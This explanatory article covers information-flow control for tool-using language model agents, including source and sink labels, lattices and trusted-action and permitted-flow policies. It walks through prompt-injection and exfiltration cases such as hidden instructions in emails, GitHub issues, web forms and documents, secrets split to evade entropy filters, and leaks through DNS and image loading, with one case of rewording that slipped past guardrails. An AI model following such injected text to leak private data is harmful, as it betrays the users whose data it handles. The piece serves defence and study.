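# Tracking the origins of prompts and the destinations of outputs in tool-using language model applications

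## How do data and instructions move through an application that uses a language model and tools?

Information-flow control for language model applications is a security measure that records where each piece of text in a prompt came from and where each output is about to go. Ordinary code then uses that record to allow the transfer, block it or ask the user. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s for operating systems and programming languages. It became relevant to language models once developers began connecting them to mailboxes, files and the web, because such applications read text from strangers while handling private data.

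A language model on its own only continues text. To let it act, a developer gives it tools, which are ordinary functions that search a mailbox, fetch a web page or send a message. People usually call the combination an agent.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an office worker who wants an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager.

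The application first sends the model a system message, in which the developer sets out how the agent should behave, along with descriptions of the tools and then a user message containing the request. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, *Function calling*, the company inserts each tool's definition into the system message, so the model receives the names and descriptions of its tools as text like any other.

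The model now returns either an answer in prose or a request to call a tool. In this task it would return a request that names a mail-search tool and gives an argument, such as the project's name, in a fixed format that a program can parse. The search has not run yet because, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application's code reads the request and either runs the search or does not run it. A security check can go between the request and its execution, because the code there is ordinary code and no wording in an email changes how it runs.

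Next the application adds the search results to the conversation as a tool message and queries the model again. The new query contains the whole exchange, including the tool definitions, the user's request, the model's earlier tool call and the emails the search returned. The model returns a second tool call, this time to send a message, with the manager's address and its summary of the emails as arguments. The application sends the message, records the success in another tool message and makes a third query. When the model returns plain text instead of a tool call, the loop ends and the user sees that text.

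Some tool calls don't pass through the application before they run. Anthropic, for example, runs web search and web page retrieval on its own servers, and one query may trigger several searches before the application receives anything. The response lists the calls and their results, but by then it is usually too late for a check in the application's own code to stop them.

Costa and colleagues also write the loop down formally, and their definition of a tool is useful for everything that follows:

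$$f : \mathcal{D} \times str^* \to \mathcal{D} \times str$$

A tool $f$ takes the current state of a data store, $\mathcal{D}$, and strings as arguments. It returns a possibly changed state and a string. The string goes into the context, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output. The change of state is the tool's effect on the world. A tool can therefore matter to security through the string it returns or the change it makes to the state, and many tools matter through both.

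### One sequence of tokens

The developer sees the conversation as a list of separate messages with named authors. Software joins these messages into one string and splits it into tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's documentation for a software library that runs such models, describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

The boundaries between messages are represented only by additional tokens. OpenAI (2025) published the exact format for its gpt-oss models. Each message begins with a marker, followed by the author's role (system, developer, user, assistant, or the name of a tool). A second marker introduces the content and a third closes the message. In OpenAI's worked example, a single string contains the developer's instruction to use a friendly tone, the definitions of the weather functions, a question about San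 Francisco, the model's tool call and the returned temperature of 20 degrees. OpenAI also ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

Models don't apply that ranking reliably, so an instruction inside an email can still influence them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of models from 2025 and found that those states corresponded more closely to how a passage sounded than to the role marker around it. A model can therefore treat a sentence in an email as the user's if it sounds like the user.

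In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models lack the standard fix for SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless program lets a visitor's input run as a database command, but the developer can fix that permanently by passing the input as a parameter, which the database engine never interprets as an instruction. A language model has no equivalent way to keep data separate from instructions, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

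### Injection and exfiltration

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model do something its user did not ask for. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, naming it after SQL injection. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of UT Austin teaching slides, distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker controls the prompt itself, from indirect injection, in which the attacker controls a file, web page, email or tool output that the agent reads later. Greshake and collaborators demonstrated indirect injection in 2023, according to the website AI Engineer.

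Tracking addresses the indirect form. Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the adversary can only tamper with what the tools fetch and watch what some tool calls do. Such an attack can do harm without stealing anything. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application.

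Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. In the email task, the search might return a stranger's message containing a request to forward the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The model may comply in its next tool call, and the application will send the email unless it checks the call first. One reason to treat exfiltration separately from other damage, according to UT Austin's slides, is that a disclosure cannot be undone the way a deleted file can be restored from a backup.

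Four terms describe the path the data took. A source is any place from which text enters the context. In this task the sources include the developer, the user and every person whose mail the search returned, so a single tool can bring in text from dozens of sources. A sink is an operation that can change something or send data out, here the tool that sends mail. The destination is the person, account, address or system that receives what the sink sends. The manager and the stranger are different destinations reached through the same sink. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and how it was derived. For the summary, it includes the emails the summary draws on and the model query that condensed them.

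OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) also uses the terms "source" and "sink" and points out that an attacker needs both. (OpenAI uses "source" more narrowly, to mean a way for the attacker to influence the system.) Some sinks are easy to overlook. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists web requests, image loading and even links that the user might click, since each can carry stolen text to whoever runs the server. A public web search brings in untrusted text and also sends the query to a third party.

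Ordinary permissions do not catch this kind of theft. An agent may be allowed both to read a confidential document and to send email, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a system that authorises each call separately cannot detect a theft that consists of combining them.

### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

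Willison's June 2025 essay gave developers a test for dangerous combinations of capabilities. The "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, anyone who can get it to read their text may be able to steal the data, and removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Often the task requires one of them. UT Austin's example is an agent that reviews a code change from an unknown contributor. The agent must read untrusted content, so the developer has to hide the secrets from it or cut off its network access.

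Willison argues that filtering out malicious text is not an adequate defence. He says vendors of such filters tend to advertise catching 95 per cent of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security because attackers can phrase the same instruction in endless ways.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) followed at the end of October and credits the trifecta as an inspiration. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of three properties within a session:

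- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent cannot restart with an empty context, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check.

The first two properties are close to Willison's, although [B] includes sensitive systems as well as private data. The main difference is that Willison's third property covers only communication to the outside, while Meta's also covers changing state, which means writing, deleting or altering something. For example, an agent might read public web pages and be able to view and delete a company's customer records, but have no way to send anything out. It would pass the trifecta test because nobody could steal the records through it, but fail the Rule of Two because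 a hostile web page could make the agent delete them.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a collection of posts from his weblog, welcomed the addition for this reason but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including [A] with [C]. An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without touching private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can only alter things that do not matter, for instance inside an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading answers this objection, but it also means that almost any agent that does work someone cares about will have [B].

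### From abilities to flows

Both tests are coarse. They check whether a session has an untrusted source, a private source and a sink, but not which text is going to which destination. The email task has all three from the start, so under either test it is equally dangerous whether the agent is about to send the summary to the manager or the mailbox to a stranger.

Meta's worked examples go further than the rule. Its remedies for an email assistant include accepting mail only from trustworthy senders, and letting the agent write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. A travel assistant may visit web addresses returned by trusted sources but not ones it constructed itself. For a coding agent, Meta suggests filtering inputs by author. These are checks on where data comes from and where it goes, so a developer who follows the rule in practice ends up doing some tracking.

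Other designers have tried to make the session rule enforceable as it stands. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), the system keeps a set $\Pi_t(a)$ of the properties of every authority that agent $a$ has held since its session began. The set may not contain untrusted input, sensitive data and an outward channel together. The properties are "sticky", so withdrawing access to a mailbox does not remove them, because whatever the agent read is still in its context. The paper describes this as an approximation to the history of information flow, not complete control of that flow. An agent that could have opened a stranger's email therefore counts as exposed even if it never did.

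The Five-Plane architecture bases the restriction on what the agent has actually read. Once a session has read confidential content, the system can stop the agent from sending anything to outside recipients, or ask the user to decide. This reflects what happened in the session more closely, but the restriction still applies to the whole session, so sending a lunch order to an outside caterer would trigger it just as sending the confidential document would.

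Information-flow control allows or blocks each transfer individually. The confidentiality rule in *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, lets data leave only if every recipient is entitled to read it. Applied to the email task, this rule lets the summary go to a manager who may read the project's mail, but stops the same tool, in the same session, from sending the mailbox to a stranger. To apply the rule, the system has to track what data went into each message.

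Programmers can follow data through ordinary software with taint tracking, which labels inputs and passes those labels to everything derived from them while a program runs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) traces the underlying rules to Bell and LaPadula in 1973 and Denning in 1976. *ActPlane* (2026) applies them to agents at the operating-system level, where a process that reads a labelled file takes on its label and can lose the right to open a network connection. Taint tracking works because each step from input to output can be inspected. This is not true of a language model, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that for now one can only assume that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs.

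## What do origin and destination reveal that the text itself does not?

A filter that reads only text has to give the same answer for the same text. This limits its use for an agent, because the same sentence can be a routine request from the personnel department or an attack from a stranger.

In its March 2026 post on prompt injection, OpenAI gives the example of an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a colleague following up on a restructuring. It asks the reader to finalize some job descriptions, check the budget with finance and review an employee's name and address. It then claims that the reader's AI assistant has full authorization to submit those details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50 per cent of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to go through the day's emails for information about a new employee process.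 OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials or name the model.

Many security vendors recommend AI firewalling, which means putting a classifier between the agent and the outside world to separate attacks from ordinary content. OpenAI says these systems usually don't catch attacks as developed as this one. A classifier would have to determine whether the company has such a compliance system and whether anybody authorized the assistant to use it. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

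The application can avoid the question by recording who sent the email. A sender outside the company cannot authorize anything, however convincing the email is. Giving the classifier the sender's address and the user's request would probably help, but the classifier would then also depend on a record of origin, and its verdict would still be an estimate that an attacker can try to change by rewording the email. Ordinary code that compares the recorded sender with a list gives the same result no matter how the email is worded.

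### Sources and sinks

An assistant should not block an email just because a stranger wrote it. Most email from strangers is harmless, and an assistant that ignored all of it would be of little use to a sales team. Most outgoing messages are harmless too. OpenAI's post therefore considers source and sink together, and describes a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For example, following a link is harmless when the user has asked for the news, but it can leak a personnel file that the agent has already read.

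OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and no amount of training will enable the worker to catch them all, so the employer also sets a refund limit in its software to cap what a dishonest customer can take. The equivalent for an agent is code that inspects each outgoing transfer. For example, ChatGPT's Safe Url checks requests to third parties for information from the conversation.

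Rewording the text doesn't get an attacker past such a check. The attacker instead has to get their text recorded as someone else's, find a sink that nobody checks, or use a destination that the rules allow. A developer can at least list those openings and close them one at a time.

### Leaks in harmless-looking pieces

Companies already run data loss prevention software, which scans outgoing data for passwords, card numbers and similar secrets. It has the same weakness as an input filter, because an attacker can change the form of the data until it no longer looks like a secret.

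In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this on an agent that automatically previews web pages. They placed an invented secret in the agent's context and had the user ask for a summary of a page. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to the researchers' server, which logged whatever arrived. They varied where the instruction appeared in the page (title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the agent was told to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

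The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 of the attack runs, or 88 per cent. It never did so in 120 control runs with harmless pages. The answer shown to the user looked normal in 95 per cent of the successful attacks, so a safety check on the final answer would have missed those attacks.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to see. Averaged over the paper's configurations, the agent contacted the server in 77 per cent of the runs with a split secret and 99 per cent of those with a whole one. The first request exposed sensitive data in 26 per cent of the split runs, compared with 97 per cent of the others. (The paper also gives a figure of 16 per cent for the first three requests together. By its own definition that figure cannot be lower than the one for the first request alone, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

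One of the study's own filters shows why small pieces get through. It calculates the Shannon entropy of each value in an outgoing web address, a measure of how random a string looks:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the string made up of character $i$. The filter blocks values of more than ten characters that score above 4, because typical access keys score between 4.5 and 5.5. But a string of $n$ characters scores at most $\log_2 n$, so a four-character piece scores at most 2. The word "page" also scores 2, so no threshold can separate the two. The filter also ignores strings that short.

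Splitting the secret does not change where the pieces came from or where they are going. Each piece derives from private data, and an instruction in a web page causes the application to send it to a server the user never mentioned. Lan and colleagues recommend taint tracking for this reason, although they did not build or test it.

They tested a simple check on destinations, with 30 runs per defence and the secret sent in one piece. Without any defence, every attack succeeded. When the system message told the model never to follow instructions from web content, 67 per cent still succeeded. Tags marking the page as untrusted made no difference on their own, and with both measures together 57 per cent of attacks succeeded. A list of permitted domains stopped every attack, even though the agent tried to send the secret each time. These attacks were easy to block because the attacker's domain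 was not on the list. A real attacker might use a permitted site that forwards requests elsewhere.

The runs with content filters are weak evidence for or against such filters. With the entropy filter on, the agent never tried to send the secret. The paper suggests that it avoided random-looking values because of the monitoring, but a filter that inspects a request after the model has written it should not affect what the model writes. The runs also did not include split secrets.

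The 88 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for current products. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, a small open model from 2024, and deliberately favoured the attacker by leaving the secret in plain view and giving the model minimal instructions. They argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but they did not test any. The finding about silent leaks depends less on the model, since a tool call appears in the final answer only if the model mentions it or the application displays it.

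### The same flow in commercial products

Security researchers have found this kind of flow in several widely used products. The cases below are demonstrations, not known thefts, but attackers do plant instructions for AI agents on live websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

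GitHub hosts code in public and private repositories, and offers a server that connects agents to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for tools. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that begins with an issue, a bug report that anyone can file on a public repository. When the user asks an agent to look at the open issues, the agent reads the attacker's text, fetches information from the user's private repositories, and publishes it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. In the demonstration, the published data included the user's salary and plans to move to South America. The source was the issue, the sink was the tool that opens pull requests, and the destination was a page anyone could read.

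The public repository belonged to the user, so an allowlist of the user's own repositories would have let the data through. The application needed to record who could read the data and compare that with who could read the destination. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, published in June 2026, shows how this works for the GitHub case. The issue is labeled "untrusted" and the private repository's content is labeled "private". Once the agent has both in its context, it may not post in public. Tasks that involve only public repositories, or only private ones, can run without interruption.

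Invariant Labs used Claude 4 Opus, which was new at the time, and reported that many off-the-shelf injection detectors failed to catch the attack. It also argued that GitHub could not solve the problem alone, because the server worked as designed and the problem came from how the agent combined its tools. It proposed restricting the agent to one repository per session.

GitHub responded in August 2025 by scanning for passwords and access keys in tool calls that involve public repositories. GitHub (2025) warned that this would not stop leaks of other data. The scan would have missed the original demonstration, which leaked a salary. In December GitHub added Lockdown mode, which shows the agent content in public repositories only if its author has permission to change the code there. This checks the content's origin, so the result doesn't depend on how the issue is worded. However, an agent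 in this mode can't help with bug reports from the public.

The same pattern appeared again in July 2026 in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer product that runs agents automatically. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that read newly assigned issues, had read access to the organization's private repositories and replied in public comments. Researchers at Noma Security got it to publish a private file, and a small change in wording got past GitHub's guardrails against this. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no fix in code, though GitHub documents Lockdown mode for these workflows.

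TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports on EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025. It was "zero-click" because the attacker only had to send an email, and the victim did not have to open a link or approve anything. The email was the source, and the private data was company information that Copilot could access. Zenity, another security company, groups EchoLeak with earlier leaks through images, going back to a 2023 demonstration against Microsoft's Bing. An application that displays an image first requests it from a server, and the requested address can contain stolen text. Image loading was the sink, and the attacker's server was the destination. Recording that the image's address contained company data and pointed outside the company would have exposed the flow, even if nobody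 had recognised the email as an attack.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, but researchers kept finding other ways to extract data. In June 2026, Microsoft patched SearchLeak, which, according to TechRadar, could take data from a user's inbox and stored files after one click. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click ways to extract data from the same product.

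Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, has had a similar series of vulnerabilities in its Agentforce agents. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes SalesBleed, in which the attacker fills in a public form for prospective customers. The form's text goes into the customer database, where an agent later reads it as part of its normal work. The agent then queries other records, such as company names and deal sizes. When the application displays a link or image, the data leaves through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. A name can contain data, and the lookup delivers that name to a server the attacker runs.

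A year earlier, Salesforce had responded to a leak called ForcedLeak by stopping its agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses, as TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* reports. SalesBleed got around this kind of control because a lookup can carry data out even when the application withholds the link. Salesforce closed the gap on 18 August 2026. Between the two incidents, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), Capsule Security had found leaks through public forms in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and both companies had issued patches. A record of origin that stayed with the form's text in the database would have helped here, because by the time the agent read the text, it was in a company record and nothing distinguished it from what an employee had typed.

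In August 2026, researchers published two flaws in Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a document found online and asks Rovo to organize some tickets. Hidden text in the document makes Rovo add the contents of tickets and internal pages to a web address and open it, which sends them to the attacker's server. Rovo opened the address without checking whether it had built the address itself. Turning off web search did not prevent the leak, because the setting did not remove the tool for opening pages. When the user reopened the chat, it showed no trace of the leak.

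In the other flaw, RovoBlast, the attacker's instructions were in a link that filled in Rovo's chat box when the victim clicked it. The instructions therefore reached the model as the user's own message, and they would have been labelled as trusted under Costa and colleagues' assumption that the user is trustworthy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, nothing marked the session as having started from an outside link. Rovo's browsing agent was then the sink, sending internal company data to an external site.

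Atlassian fixed the link flaw on 8 July. The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm a fix for the document flaw as of 8 August. It also points out that Rovo's access permissions worked as intended in both cases. The assistant read only what the victim was entitled to read, but the flaws let that data leave by a route the victim had not chosen.

### Harm that the records do not show

A record of origin identifies who wrote something, but the writer can still be wrong. An approved supplier may send incorrect bank details by mistake, or because somebody has taken over its account. GitHub's Lockdown mode has this gap because it passes on everything written by people who can change the code.

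Checks on destinations have gaps too. If a manager may read all the emails behind a summary, a confidentiality rule lets the summary through even when it is misleading or abusive. In David C's example, a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV wants only a high score sent to the recruiter, who is the right recipient. The application could record that the applicant's text influenced the score, but this is true of every applicant's score, so the record would not reveal the hidden instruction.

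Tracking can catch some mistakes that a model makes without any attacker. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet allowed to see them. An agent trying to be helpful might simply tell him. If the application has recorded who may read each email, it can work out who may read a reply based on both:

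$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

Marco is not in the result, so the agent may not send him the reply on its own, though this depends on the policy. Microsoft's post also contains a sample policy for chat messages, which allows any message if the whole context is trusted and compares the readers only if some of it is untrusted. The aim is to let users share data deliberately while preventing injected instructions from sharing it. But if an application used that policy for Alex's email and counted both colleagues as trusted, Marco would get the figures whether Alex had decided to share them or the model had made an error.

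A confidentiality check won't catch mistakes that break no rule about who may read what, such as when an agent deletes the wrong draft or misreports a sales figure to someone allowed to see it.

### Classifiers and model training

These gaps are a good reason to keep the other defences. A classifier can flag an abusive message to a permitted recipient because it reads the message. A scanner can recognise a password even if nobody labelled the file it came from. Training the model to refuse injected instructions also means that the agent attempts fewer forbidden transfers, so the application has to interrupt the user less often. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses, leaving Safe Url to deal with the rest.

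The current effectiveness of either defence is hard to quantify. OpenAI gives no rate for its training, and its 50 per cent figure is for a single attack on a 2025 product. Invariant Labs' result with Claude 4 Opus is one demonstration, also from 2025, and includes no detection rate for the classifiers that missed the attack. The 57 per cent that Lan and colleagues measured applies to instructions given to a small model, not to training. The July 2026 GitHub case is recent, but it shows only that one set of guardrails could fail.

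Even a low failure rate matters when the attacker can keep trying. Suppose that one malicious email in a hundred succeeds, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of a hundred emails gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Microsoft concludes that security cannot rest on probabilistic defences alone, and advises developers to assume that an injection or a model's mistake can trigger any action the agent can take for its user. A fixed rule, by contrast, blocks the hundredth injection attempt for the same reason as the first. But if a label is missing or wrong, the rule can let every attempt through, leaving only the classifier and the model's training to stop them.

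## What is recorded about each piece of data, and how are the records combined?

A policy engine, the ordinary code that decides whether a tool call may run, reads labels that the application has attached to the emails and web pages in the context. It does not read the emails and pages themselves. Most agent designs attach two labels to each piece of data, and *SPA* (2026) traces both to early computer security models. Confidentiality labels follow Bell and LaPadula, who wanted to keep secrets from people without clearance. Integrity labels follow Biba, who wanted to keep unreliable data from influencing actions that depend on reliable data.

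### Integrity and confidentiality labels

An integrity label records whether someone untrusted could have written or altered the data. The simplest version has two values, trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) and untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$). A developer's system message is trusted and a stranger's email is untrusted, even if the email is accurate and friendly.

A confidentiality label records who may read the data. The simplest version again has two values, public ($\mathbf{L}$, for low confidentiality) and secret ($\mathbf{H}$, for high).

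Labels with only two values are easy to assign, but they lose information that an office assistant needs. If an email from Priya and an email from Marco are both labeled "secret", the labels don't show that Marco may read only one of them. Costa and colleagues therefore also define a confidentiality label that is the set of permitted readers and an integrity label that is the set of possible writers.

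Integrity labels can name websites as well as people. In an example from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a program that has read from phony.com carries that name in its integrity label. If it then tries to write to a sink that requires the user's own integrity, it fails with an error.

Some products fall between the two versions. According to its documentation, Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has two integrity values and three levels of confidentiality: public, private and user identity. User identity is the highest level and is for passwords and personal data.

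### Order and join

When an agent summarizes three emails, the summary needs a label too. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) provides the mathematics for this by arranging labels in a lattice, a structure that orders them and has a rule for combining them.

The relation $a \sqsubseteq b$ means that label $b$ is at least as restrictive as label $a$, so data labelled $a$ may flow into something labelled $b$. For example, $\mathbf{T} \sqsubseteq \mathbf{U}$ and $\mathbf{L} \sqsubseteq \mathbf{H}$. The order is partial, so some pairs of labels have no ranking. The labels {Alex, Priya} and {Alex, Marco}, for instance, are unranked because each admits someone the other excludes.

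For sets, the ordering runs in opposite directions. Adding a possible writer makes data less trustworthy, while adding a permitted reader makes it less secret:

$$W_1 \sqsubseteq W_2 \iff W_1 \subseteq W_2 \qquad\qquad R_1 \sqsubseteq R_2 \iff R_1 \supseteq R_2$$

The rule for combining is the join, written $\sqcup$. It gives the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both inputs:

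$$\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U} \qquad \mathbf{L} \sqcup \mathbf{H} = \mathbf{H} \qquad W_1 \sqcup W_2 = W_1 \cup W_2 \qquad R_1 \sqcup R_2 = R_1 \cap R_2$$

When data from two sources is combined, the result's writers are the union of the sources' writers, because anyone who could write to either source could have influenced the result. Only people allowed to read both sources may read the result, since it may reveal either one, so its readers are the intersection of the two sets.

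A complete label is a pair, and the application joins labels one part at a time. Combining a public web page, $(\mathbf{U}, \mathbf{L})$, with a confidential company report, $(\mathbf{T}, \mathbf{H})$, gives $(\mathbf{U}, \mathbf{H})$, the most restrictive label. The result doesn't depend on the order in which the data arrives, so an application can keep one running label and update it with each new item. Each update either leaves the label unchanged or makes it more restrictive.

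### Alex, Priya and Marco

In Microsoft's example, Alex's agent drafts a reply from Priya's sales preview, readable by {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's question, readable by {Alex, Marco}. The intersection is {Alex}, so the agent may not send the reply to Marco automatically. Now suppose that Priya had copied Marco on her email. Her email then has three readers, and the calculation becomes

$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}, \text{Marco}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\}$$

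Marco is in the result, so the agent can reply without asking Alex. The code needed only the address lines to work this out.

The same calculation also stops harmless messages, because the label covers everything that might have influenced a reply, whether or not it did. In the original version, the agent can't tell Marco that the figures aren't ready, because it wrote that reply after reading Priya's email. It can't send Priya a note of thanks either, because she isn't allowed to read Marco's email. If the agent had answered Marco before opening Priya's email, the label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply.

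### The labelled loop

Costa and colleagues add labels at each step of the agent loop. At the start, the system message, the user's request and the tool descriptions are normally labelled trusted and public, but a developer can choose another label, which matters if users type secrets into their requests. When a tool returns a result, the tool or a wrapper around it attaches a label, and the application joins that label into the context label.

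The application then queries the model and gives the response the context label, because by default it has to assume that everything in the context influenced the response. A proposed tool call and the arguments the model wrote therefore carry the same label. The policy engine compares these labels with the rule for that tool before the call runs. If the call breaks the rule, the application can report the refusal to the model, which may find another way to do the task.

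If the call runs, the result gets a label too:

$$\ell_{\text{result}} = \ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n \sqcup \bigsqcup_{x \in \text{Read}(f)} \tau(x)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the label on the decision to call tool $f$, $\ell_1$ to $\ell_n$ are the labels on its arguments, and $\tau(x)$ is the stored label of each item the tool may read. The application puts the same label on anything the tool may have changed. If an agent saves a stranger's text in a note and opens the note later, the text is still labeled untrusted.

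The record for a tool's result includes the origins of the decision to call the tool and of the arguments passed to it, because these can determine what the tool returns. For example, a search of a trusted database gives an untrusted result if a stranger's email influenced the search terms, since the stranger may have affected which records the tool returned.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) follows these labels through an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports. The agent reads a public issue, which the tool labels untrusted and public. The issue ends with an instruction to post the contents of a file of access keys, and the model follows it. The framework lets the agent open the file, whose contents are trusted and private, so the context becomes untrusted and private. When the agent tries to post the keys as a comment, the framework blocks the call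 or asks the user, because the comment tool accepts only public data. An attempt to overwrite a file would also fail, because the tool for that cannot run in an untrusted context.

The example depends on the tools labelling their results. When Microsoft published it in May 2026, the framework treated unlabelled tool output as trusted and public. Microsoft now documents the default as untrusted and public, and says that a tool someone forgot to label therefore "fails closed rather than open". This is true of integrity, but private data from such a tool would still count as public, so a confidentiality check would let it go anywhere. *APPA* (2026) instead records an unlabelled tool's label as unknown. A check then passes only if it would still pass once someone had filled in the missing label.

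### The two basic policies

Costa and colleagues describe two policies that use these labels. Kolluri, Sharma and others at Microsoft call these policies "trusted action" and "permitted flow" in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026).

The trusted-action policy applies to consequential calls, such as payments, deletions and outgoing messages. It requires the joined label of the decision and the arguments to be trusted:

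$$\text{integrity}(\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n) = \mathbf{T}$$

Kolluri and colleagues relax this slightly, so that only the arguments that matter for the call have to be trusted.

The permitted-flow policy applies to calls that send data. Every recipient must be among the permitted readers of the data $d$:

$$\text{Recipients} \subseteq \text{Readers}(d)$$

A developer can use either policy alone, require both, or accept a call that satisfies at least one. For a call that sends data, the results are:

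| Context | May the recipient read the data? | Trusted action alone | Permitted flow alone | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Yes | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Trusted | No | Allow | Block | Block | Allow |
| Untrusted | Yes | Block | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Untrusted | No | Block | Block | Block | Block |

A policy that restricts data to permitted readers limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it, because a stranger's email can still change what the agent tells those readers. The policy also does not cover a call that deletes a file, because the call has no recipient to check.

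The trusted action policy prevents untrusted text from triggering the call, but it lets the agent send a secret to anyone if everything in the context is trusted. Costa and colleagues assume that such a release is intentional, although it could be the model's mistake.

Requiring both policies gives the strongest protection but interrupts the most work. An agent that sends a colleague a summary of a public web page would fail the trusted-action policy, even though the colleague could read the page anyway. For tools that send data, Kolluri and colleagues therefore require an action to satisfy only one of the policies. The agent can send the summary, and the user can deliberately share a confidential plan with a new supplier, but a web page cannot make the agent send the plan to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Tools that change something without sending data must still satisfy the trusted-action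 policy.

### Endorsement and declassification

Sharing the plan with the supplier is declassification, a deliberate decision to release data to people its label excludes. Security researchers call it "robust" when an attacker's text cannot cause it. *Flowsh* gets this property by accepting either policy, as Kolluri and colleagues do.

Endorsement is the equivalent for integrity, a deliberate decision to treat some untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks, each of which requires a consequential call. The user could approve each call separately, or endorse the email once before the model reads it, which would let the agent do all ten tasks without further questions. The second option relies on the user reading the email carefully, because the endorsement also covers any extra instruction the user overlooked.

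Their agent has no similar option for declassification. They argue that whether to release a private fact often depends on the situation, so the user should approve the particular call instead of permanently marking the data as public.

### How much data one label covers

A label can cover anything from a whole session to a single argument. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has an experimental feature that keeps one label for the whole context. Microsoft, which worked with GitHub on the feature, says the agent updates the label after each tool result and attaches it to later calls. A single label is simple to build, but one comment from a stranger makes every later call untrusted.

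Microsoft's Agent Framework can label each item that a tool returns, so trusted and untrusted messages from the same mailbox search can have different labels. For a web agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labelling text by the site it came from.

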